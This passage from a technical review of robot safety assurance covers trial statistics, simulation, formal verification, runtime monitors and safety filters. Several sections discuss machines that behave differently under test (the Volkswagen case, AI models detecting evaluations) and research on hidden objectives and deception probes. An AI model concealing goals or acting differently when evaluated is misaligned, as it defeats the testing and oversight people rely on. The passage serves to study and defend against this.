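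Simulation can provide this much testing. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads by 2020 and more than 10 billion in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. They add that the doubt then becomes whether the test software and the pass/fail check are completely trustworthy.

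Reviewers can't assume that a simulator always errs in the same direction. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, reports tests of learned controllers on some of the same tasks in simulation and on real robot arms. The team expected higher success rates in simulation, where there is less uncertainty, but two tasks had higher success rates on the real robots. One was turning a mug the right way up. The simulator stopped each run at a time limit, whereas a human operator let the real robot finish. When the team applied the same limit to the real runs, the success rate was similarly low. The team had no explanation for the other task, putting a kiwi in the centre of a table.

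Physical trials can help correct a simulator's results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a small number of real trials with a large number of simulated ones and still obtain a valid confidence interval. In principle, a tester can run the same set-ups in reality and in simulation, measure the average difference and adjust the simulated result by that amount. This is useful for estimating whether a robot succeeds about 70% or 80% of the time, but it is little help with rare failures. If 300 paired runs reveal no case in which the robot fails only in reality, such cases could still make up as many as one in 100, and further simulated runs would not reduce that figure.

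### Trials of learned controllers

Researchers usually evaluate learned controllers by measuring how often the robot completes a task, often over only a few trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that practical constraints often limit evaluations of object-handling robots to 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands and finds that only 70 of the papers state how many trials a success rate is based on.

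The table shows how wide the uncertainty is. The ranges for 10 and 100 trials follow *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that runs in simulation, and the range for 20 trials follows *Physical AI* (2026), a survey.

| Successful trials | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | About 20% to 80% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 37 of 40 | 80% to 98% |
| 50 of 100 | About 40% to 60% |
| 3,000 of 3,000 | 99.9% to 100% |

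A perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a robot that fails one time in six. Comparing two controllers takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each controller. Tests that stop as soon as the answer is clear can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a small but unusually thorough study, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of learned controller to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones, and ran 1,340 trials on a cheap robot arm. One controller, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after training on 12 human demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. Cowling also tested the same trained controllers twice, in blocks of ten trials with the same ball positions, and the two scores differed by two successes on average. A maker who reports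 that an update raised the score from six out of ten to eight may therefore have measured only chance.

Cowling adapted the same vision-language-action model, π0.5, to the task in two ways that differed only in which weights the training could change. One version succeeded in 4 of 110 trials and the other in 130 of 200. A reviewer should therefore be wary of applying test results for one version of a model to another that has been adapted differently. Another controller, SmolVLA, never started moving in 47% of its trials. This would count as a failure at the task but might be safe, so a reviewer can learn little about danger from a success rate.

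Definitions of success vary. Abuelsamen found that one paper on grasping required the robot to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. In a third paper, the controller determined when it had reached its goal, and the researchers measured the error at that moment. A reviewer who receives only a success rate also needs to know the criterion and who or what applied it.

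The Toyota study tested more carefully, with 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, controller and condition. The trials were blind and in random order, which makes it harder for the testers' expectations to influence the result. Even so, when a robot succeeds in half of 50 trials, its true success rate remains uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Such trials can show whether one controller is much more capable than another, but they are thousands of times too few to support a claim about one dangerous failure per million hours. That claim has to rest on something other than trials of the learned controller.

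### Machines that behave differently under test

More trials do not help if a machine behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars contained software that could recognise an official laboratory emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software kept the emission controls fully active during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

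A team at West Virginia University found the difference by testing three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the tests. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted what the software did only after the authorities made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

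A robot could detect similar signs, such as a marked test floor, a dummy on a rail or a standard set of objects. Even without fraud, a learned controller may do well in a test hall just because it was trained there, and small changes in the surroundings can make it perform better or worse. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, a controller failed to move from its starting position in 89 of 200 runs under standard conditions, but the team did not see this problem under altered conditions. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently as a result.

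The best safeguard is probably to measure the machine in ordinary use with equipment the maker does not control, the method that caught Volkswagen. For the storeroom robot, a reviewer could put independent cameras in a customer's warehouse, without telling the maker which warehouse, and compare the stopping distances with those from the official test. A large difference would be strong evidence that the official test does not represent ordinary use. A close match would be weaker evidence that it does, because the robot might behave differently in a situation that did not arise while the cameras were there.

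## What can be proved about the software, and what learned controllers leave unproved

Trials only sample a robot's behaviour, so they cannot establish a rate as low as one dangerous failure per million hours. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software meets a requirement in every case, including cases that might not arise in a century of testing. However, the proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings that someone has to write.

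### Model checking on a very small controller

In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a set of states and the permitted steps between them, and writes the requirement as a formula. A program then searches every state the system can reach. Suppose the storeroom robot's controller has three modes and follows the rules in this table.

| Current mode | Next mode if nobody is near | Next mode if a person is near |
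|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Driving | Waiting |
| Driving | Driving, or gripping once at the shelf | Waiting |
| Gripping | Gripping, or driving once it has the box | Gripping, or driving once it has the box |

A person may arrive or leave at any step, so each mode can occur with or without a person nearby, which makes six states. Whenever a person is near, the robot must not be driving one step later. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is G(near → X ¬driving). G means "at every moment", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not".

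The program starts with the robot waiting and nobody near. It lists the states that can follow, then the states that can follow those, until it finds no new ones. This controller can reach all six states and has 18 possible steps between them. Eight steps begin with a person near, and two of those end with the robot driving. The program therefore reports a counterexample in which the robot drives to the shelf, a worker walks up while it is gripping the box, and the robot drives off anyway. The programmer included a check for people in the other two modes but forgot it in the gripping mode.

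Suppose the programmer changes the last rule so that a robot that has its box waits if a person is near. A second search finds that none of the eight steps now ends in driving. Because the search covered every reachable state, the requirement holds for every run of the model, however long.

A controller that never left waiting mode would also pass. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system that keeps the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. So a reviewer also needs requirements that something useful eventually happens, such as the robot fetching the box. The repaired controller fails that requirement because the model allows a person to stand nearby forever. To prove that the robot eventually fetches the box, the engineer would have to assume, among other things, that people eventually leave, and the result would depend on that assumption.

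Real systems have so many possible states that engineers have to simplify. Fifty yes/no sensors alone have more than a quadrillion possible combinations of readings. According to Fisher and colleagues, engineers cannot currently check most systems of realistic industrial size exhaustively unless they divide the system into parts and prove that the results for the parts combine into a result for the whole.

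### Theorem proving and reachability analysis

Theorem proving derives a requirement from stated assumptions through logical steps that a program checks. One proof can cover infinitely many values of a quantity such as speed. For example, ignoring reaction time, a robot that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If the robot always keeps this distance shorter than the gap to a stationary obstacle, a theorem prover can show that it won't hit the obstacle at any speed. Such proofs often need a specialist to guide the program.

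Reachability analysis calculates everywhere a robot could be after a given time. If a robot starts within 5 cm of a mark and drives at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second, after two seconds it must be between 1.75 and 2.25 metres from the mark, so it cannot have hit a shelf at 2.4 metres. For more complicated motion, the calculation usually overestimates the region the robot can reach, so it may fail to prove that a safe robot is safe, but it should not wrongly prove that a dangerous one is safe.

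### The Care-O-bot household study

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) applied model checking to the Care-O-bot, the domestic robot whose users can assemble new behaviours. The robot worked in a suburban house near Hatfield, England, that the University of Hertfordshire had fitted with more than 50 sensors. It chose its actions using 31 if-then rules, such as "if the tray is raised and empty, lower it".

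The team translated the rules into a model, added a simulated resident and checked four properties. The first was that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen when the resident sends it there, and the second was the same for the sofa. The third was that if the resident has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, the robot eventually offers to watch with them. The fourth was that at 5 p.m. the robot registers that medicine is due.

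All four properties held. The team then made the simulated resident more realistic, using a sensor log of a person who lived in the house for about four and a half days. The table shows the work needed to check the kitchen property.

| Model of the resident | States searched | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six possible choices each hour | 302,160 | 10 seconds |
| The first 21 hours of the log, replayed exactly | 114,501 | 8 seconds |
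| 26 activities, one at a time | 1.1 million | 107 seconds |
| 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4.5 million | 15 minutes |

The properties held in every version. This is good evidence about the rules, but the models assumed that the sensors were always right and that only one person lived in the house. The medicine property covered only the robot's internal record that medicine was due, so it would hold even if the robot never gave the reminder aloud.

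Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, built a second model of the same 31 rules, but could not prove any of the properties proved in an early version of the household study. In the earlier model, the doorbell never rang and only one behaviour could be triggered at a time. The second model included the robot's priorities and let the sensor readings change at any moment, so a robot on its way to the kitchen (priority 40) could break off to answer the doorbell (priority 70).

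The designers probably wanted the robot to answer the door first. But an alert about an open fridge could also cut short a medicine reminder, which is more worrying, and the study did not check this case. The reminder had priority 50 and other behaviours could interrupt it, while the fridge alert had priority 60.

Both proofs were correct, but their models were based on different assumptions about the same robot. A reviewer who saw only the first model would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The number of states searched would not have revealed it, because the second model was smaller, with 130,593 states. The second model also left out delays of a minute or less, so it could not be used to check whether the robot reacts promptly.

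### The BERT 2 handover study

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) compared proof, simulation and physical trials on a single task, in which a robot hands a person a table leg. The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body in Bristol that checks the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure before letting go. The researchers set a target success rate of at least 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

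The team used a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a requirement is to hold. With no measurements available, they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time, and the calculated success rate was almost 100%. In a simulator running the robot's actual control code, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the leg sometimes slipped from the gripper, a possibility the formal model did not include. Ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

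The researchers looked for the causes of the disagreement. The simulator had exaggerated the slipping because some of its physical values were placeholders. The formal model had let the robot reread its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading hardly mattered, but in the trials each sensor error the team counted ended in a failed handover. The next table shows how the calculated success rate fell as the team corrected the formal model.

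| Cumulative change to the formal model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with guessed sensor accuracy | Over 99.999% |
| Sensor error rates taken from the trials | Over 99.999% |
| Only one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Gripper drops the leg in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| Motion-planning software fails in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

The corrected simulator gave 87.8%. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had adjusted both models using failure rates from the trials. Multiplying the success rates for the pressure sensor, location sensor, gripper and planner (0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998) also gives 88.0%. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have produced a similar figure. The earlier disagreements were more useful, because they exposed the forgotten gripper and the mistaken treatment of the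 sensors. Simulation also revealed a software crash that occurred once in 500 runs and never in the 100 trials.

The formal model contained no distances or speeds, so it left out three requirements about physical danger. One was that the robot must start at a restricted speed, and in 20 of 98 trials it did not.

The model checker proved that the robot never releases the leg when the person is not ready, but only on the assumption that no sensor ever mistakes an unready person for a ready one. The team had set the rate of this error to zero because every volunteer in the trials was ready. In simulation, the automatic check counted a person as ready whenever the sensors indicated it. None of the three methods therefore tested whether a sensor error could make the robot drop the leg.

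### How far a proof reaches

A proof is about a model of the robot, and it applies to the robot itself only as far as the model is accurate. The installed software has to match the model, and the sensors, motors and people have to behave in ways the model allows. The verification tool must also be free of errors that could affect the result. Fisher and colleagues call a system model "necessarily an abstraction" and recommend validating the results of a proof against the actual environment. Some tools can generate a robot's software directly from the proved model. This makes mismatches between the model and the code less likely, but the model's assumptions about the world still need checking.

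Proof is still valuable to a reviewer because it can replace one large claim with several smaller ones. Testing whether a robot ever drives towards a person would take an enormous number of trials. If a proof reduces this to claims about the scanner's reaction time, the brakes and the installed software, a reviewer can examine each separately. Some may still be hard to verify, particularly the claim that the scanner detects everyone. The reviewer should ask for the model and its assumptions as well as the result, and should change any doubtful assumption to see whether the proved property still holds.

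### Certifying a robot layer by layer

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, each with its own kind of evidence. The reactions layer handles rapid adjustments, such as keeping the wheels on course. The rules layer applies explicit rules for normal operation, such as giving way at a crossing. The principles layer deals with situations that the rules do not cover, or in which following them would cause harm. For example, a drone about to crash should enter a restricted but unpopulated area if it would otherwise crash among people.

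Simulation and tests of individual skills suit the reactions layer. Model checking suits the rules layer, and if the software represents the robot's goals and beliefs explicitly, the check can also cover why the robot chose an action. In the principles layer, a reviewer could verify the order of priorities if the priorities are explicit in the software. If they aren't, the reviewer could test the robot in staged dilemmas.

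The proposal would also require regulators to state which rules the robot must obey, what overall behaviour they expect and what must never happen, including things too obvious to tell a person. They would have to say how busy the robot will be, so that it cannot pass by doing nothing. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with the licence a person needs for the same job, then adding abilities that examiners take for granted. For instance, a human pilot would notice if a wing came off, but software needs an explicit requirement to do so.

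This scheme sensibly matches evidence to the parts of a robot, and it would show a reviewer which layer lacks evidence. The principles layer is the weakest, because people disagree about when a robot should break a rule, and Fisher and colleagues treat how to specify ethical reasoning as an open problem. The scheme is also hard to apply to a vision-language-action model, which may have no separate rules layer to check.

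### Why reading a learned controller reveals so little

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the choice between explicit rules and learning as a compromise, because rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems usually scale better to complicated tasks.

The code that runs a neural network is fairly simple. In each of many layers, it mostly multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a standard function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The same code could run a network that stops for people or one that drives into them, because the difference lies in the weights. Even a unit, which combines many weights, may respond to several unrelated things, so one that responds to people might also respond to coat stands. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes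 this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Designers can keep part of a robot checkable by using an explicit planner and limiting learning to individual skills. Quartey describes a system called PACTS, whose learned skills produce movements and predict their effects, for example that the gripper will be holding the book. The robot's software can use these predictions to follow progress and replan. A reviewer could check the plan against rules about the order of actions and forbidden areas, but would still need other evidence that each skill has the effect the plan relies on.

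### What neural-network verification can bound

Neural-network verification proves limits on a network's output for every input within a stated range. For example, a single unit might calculate a speed in metres per second as max(0, 2x − y), where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible speed is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the unit can never exceed a limit of 1.2 metres per second within those ranges.

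A verifier can pass such ranges through a network layer by layer, but the ranges tend to widen until they are too loose to prove anything. An exact calculation has to account for whether each unit's result is positive or has been replaced with zero. A network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so verifiers need ways to rule out most of them without checking each one.

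In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and only five inputs, including distance, angle and speed. They proved, for example, that one network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Because the inputs were physical quantities, engineers could state precisely which situations the proof covered.

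Networks that process camera images are much harder to verify. Verifiers have handled some image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but typically only for small changes to particular images. They can prove that slightly altering the brightness of one photograph will not make the network miss a worker it had detected, but not that the network detects every crouching worker, because nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that contain one. Vision-language-action models often have billions of weights, and even a verifier fast enough to handle them would need that definition.

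The arithmetic needs checking too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images that fooled networks at points where a verifier had certified the networks as robust. The cause was the difference between exact numbers and the rounded numbers that computers use. Neural-network verification therefore has the same limit as other proofs, even though it analyses the network's actual weights.

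A bound on one output covers only part of a robot's behaviour, because each movement changes the next image. Extending the proof to a whole journey requires a model of the robot, its camera and its surroundings. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an attempt at this for an underwater inspection robot. Engineers verified the networks that interpret its sonar and aspects of the complete control loop, and used reachability analysis to allow for uncertainty about the environment.

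### Evidence from data and development

Where proof is impractical, reviewers have to rely more on evidence about how the maker built and tested the controller. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, organises this evidence into six stages. The maker defines what the learned component is for, sets its safety requirements, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and integrates it into the wider system. At each stage, the maker produces evidence and argues that it is sufficient.

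In the data stage, the most distinctive in AMLAS, the maker checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If the storeroom robot must detect workers, its data might need to include people who are kneeling, wearing dark clothing, poorly lit or partly hidden by pallets. The maker should also set aside verification data that the developers do not use to build the model.

A reviewer can check much of this, for instance by counting the images of kneeling workers, inspecting a sample of the labels and looking for near-copies of training images in the verification set. These checks can expose a poor dataset, but they can't establish that a network trained on a good one will behave safely, because the network may have learned the wrong cue, such as a yellow jacket instead of a person.

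The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, connects AI with functional safety, the engineering discipline behind performance levels. It distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient. It also considers how the AI is used, since a network that triggers an emergency stop needs stronger evidence than one that chooses the shortest route. The report offers guidance, not requirements that a maker could claim to meet. Its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. Even then, following a good process would be indirect evidence, whereas a performance level is a claim about how often a stop fails.

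### Can behavioural tests support claims about hidden properties?

Seth and Sankarapu, writing about advanced general-purpose AI rather than robots, argue that no amount of behavioural testing is enough to verify some claims. They examined 21 governance documents, including the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, and concluded that many presuppose evidence that independent assessors cannot currently obtain. One example is evidence that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but does not reveal during testing. A model that conceals such an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that has none.

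This reasoning is sound, and it applies to any robot whose learned planner can distinguish a test from ordinary use. But measurements in ordinary use, like those that exposed Volkswagen's software, make concealment harder and can reveal it. Good results from them should therefore increase a reviewer's confidence, though they cannot prove that nothing is hidden.

The claim about what governance "demands" is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu inferred the level of access each document's evidence would require, and acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal text. They also distinguish what a law accepts from what an outsider could verify, so a maker may satisfy a law with documents that would not convince a sceptical engineer.

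Many legal requirements for robots concern outward behaviour, such as speed, force and staying within a movement space. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for such narrow claims. They also suggest that testing works in aviation and medicine partly because physics or chemistry limits what the products can do. A robot's motors similarly limit the force it can apply. A planner that accepts open instructions is less constrained, because it could cause harm with slow, gentle movements, for example by bringing someone the wrong medicine. The argument against relying on behavioural evidence is therefore much stronger for a claim that the planner will never misuse its abilities than for a claim about stopping distance.

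One proposed remedy is to add three kinds of evidence from inside the model. The first comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict properties such as whether an answer is deceptive. The second comes from activation patching, which alters parts of that activity to find which affect the model's behaviour. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent assessor would repeat all three analyses in a secure computing environment and publish the results even if the checks failed.

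Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers from language models and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Such probes may be useful in an audit, but at that false-alarm rate a robot making ten decisions a second would produce about six false alarms a minute. They consider probes and smaller-scale patching feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, so size alone should not prevent the use of these methods on many robot controllers. The bigger difficulty is that their evidence comes from language models, and a probe for deceptive answers has no obvious equivalent for a clumsy grip or a failure to detect a worker.

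### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal workings, has produced some useful results. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the tools rather than the data.

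Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious method meant to separate a network's activity into understandable features, have performed worse than simple probes on several practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu report that Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks towards more practical aims.

Seth and Sankarapu want more evidence from inside models, but they consider interpretability too immature to verify claims about hidden properties on its own. The most promising results depended on weights, internal activity or test data that independent assessors do not have under current rules. Full activation patching is also not yet practical in secure computing environments for models with 405 billion weights or more.

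A reviewer should treat interpretability as a way to find faults, not as grounds for approval. Suppose a probe can usually tell from a robot's internal activity whether a person is in view, but it finds no sign of a worker crouching in front of the camera. That would be a good reason to investigate the robot's perception. If the probe does find the worker, the planner may still not use that information, so the reviewer would have to test whether the robot stops.

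## Safety limits and monitors that act while the robot runs

When engineers cannot prove that a learned controller is safe, they often instead verify a much simpler layer that can overrule it. In the storeroom robot, this layer is the safety controller. The reviewer has far less software to examine, but has to check that the layer detects danger in time and that its response is safe.

### Switching to a trusted controller

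The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, credits to Sha (2001). Engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned one, normally drives the robot. A runtime monitor, a separate program or device that checks the running robot against a stated rule, switches to a simpler safe controller when danger approaches. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the safe controller need not be able to do the robot's job. In the storeroom, it would only need to brake smoothly and keep hold of the box.

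A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor backup, because both copies would probably make the same mistakes, such as taking a crouching worker for a sack. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such shared faults as common in learned components.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. If the safe controller needs 25 cm to stop the robot, switching 10 cm from a worker is too late. Engineers therefore calculate the set of positions and speeds from which recovery is certain. A very cautious calculation makes the monitor intervene needlessly. To avoid this, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot design that recalculates the set for the current situation and chooses between several safe controllers. The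 design remained safe when the researchers injected faults and when a learned controller was driving.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system on a small rover that a neural network drove through a 20-metre corridor course. The monitor and safe controller ran in an isolated part of the same computer, without internet access, and used only laser distance readings, which arrived ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. They tested this by driving the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second and by throwing a cardboard box in front of it. In the box test, the system issued the stop command within a tenth of a second.

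The team set the size of these zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so a more slippery floor could make the zones too small. They also kept the side zones small, since larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the system is designed on the assumption that the network cannot be trusted. When the team doubled the network's output in a simulated attack, the safe controller slowed the rover where necessary, and the rover finished the course. This is encouraging, but a test at up to 2 metres per second does not show that the side zones are large enough at 3 metres per second.

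### Limits on speed, force and space

Simpler layers enforce fixed limits. A limit is safety-rated if a safety function with a stated performance level enforces it. A speed setting in the ordinary software is not safety-rated, because a fault in that software could change it.

A limit on space has to take effect before the robot reaches the boundary. The storeroom robot described earlier travels 10 cm before it starts to brake and another 15 cm while braking, so the layer must act at least 25 cm before the boundary. Force limits work well when an arm presses slowly against someone, because the joint sensors can detect the rising force in time to respond. In a fast collision, the force may peak before the motors can react. The injury then depends largely on the robot's speed and moving mass, and doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A force limit therefore usually needs a speed limit as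 well.

Reviewers can check fixed limits with a tape measure, a speed sensor and a force gauge. But a limit strict enough for a crowded aisle also slows the robot in an empty one, which gives owners a reason to want the limit relaxed.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts a robot's commands more tightly as its safety margin shrinks. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains the method. An engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the safety limit and negative beyond it. The robot may use only commands that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. In the simplest case, α(h) = h, so the amount by which h falls per second may not exceed its current value.

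For the storeroom robot, h could be the distance to the worker minus a fixed minimum distance. If the robot is 0.5 metres beyond the minimum, the two may approach each other at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

| Margin h | Highest closing speed | Robot's limit if the worker stands still | Robot's limit if the worker approaches at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s forwards | 0.1 m/s forwards |
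| 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s forwards | Must stand still |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s forwards | Must retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | Must not approach | Must retreat at 0.4 m/s or faster |

If the robot always approaches a stationary worker as fast as the rule allows, the margin falls from 50 cm to about 18 cm after one second and 2.5 cm after three, but never reaches zero. A program called a safety filter applies the rule by changing the planner's command as little as possible. At a margin of 50 cm, it would leave a command of 30 cm per second unchanged and reduce a command of 80 cm per second to 50 cm per second. The filter needs no information about how the planner chose the command, so it can supervise a learned controller.

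The guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists. Suppose the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second when the margin is 0.5 metres. The robot would have to retreat at 1.1 metres per second, but its top speed is 1 metre per second. The maker can instead offer a weaker guarantee. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) uses passive safety, which requires only that no collision occurs while the robot is moving. Someone could still walk into a stationary robot, but that is usually much less dangerous.

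Ames and colleagues note that noise and errors in the model can push a system past its limit, after which the method steers it back. If the limit were the point of contact with a worker, the robot would already have hit the worker by then, so the minimum distance has to include an allowance for such errors.

A filter can also interfere with the controller it supervises. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that reliably reaches its target alone may fail to do so with a filter. For example, the storeroom robot might halt in front of an obstacle and stay there instead of going around it. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes a more serious problem, in which a filter enforces its stated limit while another part of the system's state grows without bound. In principle, a robot could keep its distance from a worker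 while a hanging load swung more and more violently. A reviewer should therefore want tests of the filter and controller together, as well as a proof about the filter.

### Turning a rule into a monitor

Runtime verification checks a robot's actual behaviour against a formal rule, either while the robot runs or afterwards from its logs. Engineers turn the rule into a small program, called a monitor, that reads the messages passing between the robot's components. For example, the storeroom robot may be allowed to open its gripper only when the box is resting on a surface. Whenever a message shows that the gripper is opening, the monitor looks for another showing that the shelf is bearing the weight, and raises an alarm if there is none.

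A runtime monitor does not have to search through every possible state, as model checking does, so it remains practical for large systems. However, it checks only what actually happens. If a rule must always hold, one violation is enough to show that the robot does not satisfy it, but a month without an alarm means only that the monitor has not detected a violation so far.

In the space-debris study discussed earlier, *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues wrote monitors for eight of the 20 requirements and ran them on logs from a simulator and from real robot arms. They also deliberately reduced the gripper's force to 40 newtons, below the required 180. The target slipped out, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations. This shows that the monitors could catch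 that fault, but the team introduced no others, and because the monitors read logs after the event, they could not have prevented the slip.

The monitors were probably more useful for exposing faults in the requirements. The arm was supposed to pull the target back by 0.3 to 0.5 metres. It did so in simulation, but the real arm's safety mode allowed only a shorter pull. The required grip force was the gripper's maximum, which the real gripper could not always reach. The team relaxed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and 100 to 180 newtons, basing the distance on similar real cases and the force on experiments. Such changes can be reasonable, but a reviewer should ask for evidence that the weaker requirement is still safe, because any robot will pass if its maker relaxes the requirements far enough.

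A monitor also doesn't check what its input numbers measure or what units they are in. The paper gives the pulling distance in metres in its list of requirements and in centimetres elsewhere, while the log contains a number with no unit. The simulator measured grip force with simulated fingertip sensors, whereas the real gripper estimated it from the motor current, so the same rule checked two different measurements.

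Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact. This was true in the experiments because nobody had set the target moving, but in orbit the robot would need some way to check.

### The ARIAC separation-distance study

The Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC) is a simulated factory contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2020, a team could get the highest score even if its robot came dangerously close to a simulated worker. In *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition* (2020), Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues therefore turned the ISO/TS 15066 separation formula into a monitor that needed no access to the competitors' source code. When the monitor detected a robot about to hit a worker, it recorded an error but did not stop the robot.

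The monitor's settings deserve as much attention as its result. The team used a sensing delay of 1 second, a stopping time of 1.5 seconds and an extra allowance of 2.6 metres. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, these settings give a minimum distance of 7.6 metres, about seven times the storeroom robot's. The team also set the braking distance to zero, which is odd for a robot that takes 1.5 seconds to stop. The 2.6-metre allowance may well cover the braking distance, but a reviewer would have to ask whether it does.

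The competition software did not publish the positions and speeds of the robot and worker as messages, so the team added a program that read them from the simulator and published them 100 times a second. A monitor on a real robot would have to estimate these values from imperfect sensors. The study is good evidence that engineers can turn a clause of a standard into a working check, but it provides no evidence about how well the check would work in a factory.

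The organisers later enforced the rule. When a team's overhead robot came too close to a simulated worker, the software penalised the team, disabled the robot for 15 seconds and instantly moved the worker to a safe place (Becker, Downs and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of the Human Presence among Robots in the ARIAC 2023*). Moving the worker prevented an aggressive worker from keeping the robot permanently disabled. Real factories cannot move workers this way, so a stop that anyone can trigger may keep a robot idle for long periods. The simulated workers could be helpful, indifferent or antagonistic, but these personalities affected the robots less predictably than the designers had expected.

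### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) combined proof with a monitor that could stop a real robot. ROS is a widely used collection of robot software, much of it unverified. Their inspection robot used an ordinary ROS navigation program, and a small separate program ordered a stop if the laser scanner detected an obstacle within 5 cm. A third program passed the navigator's speed commands to the wheels, but replaced them with zero if it received a stop order.

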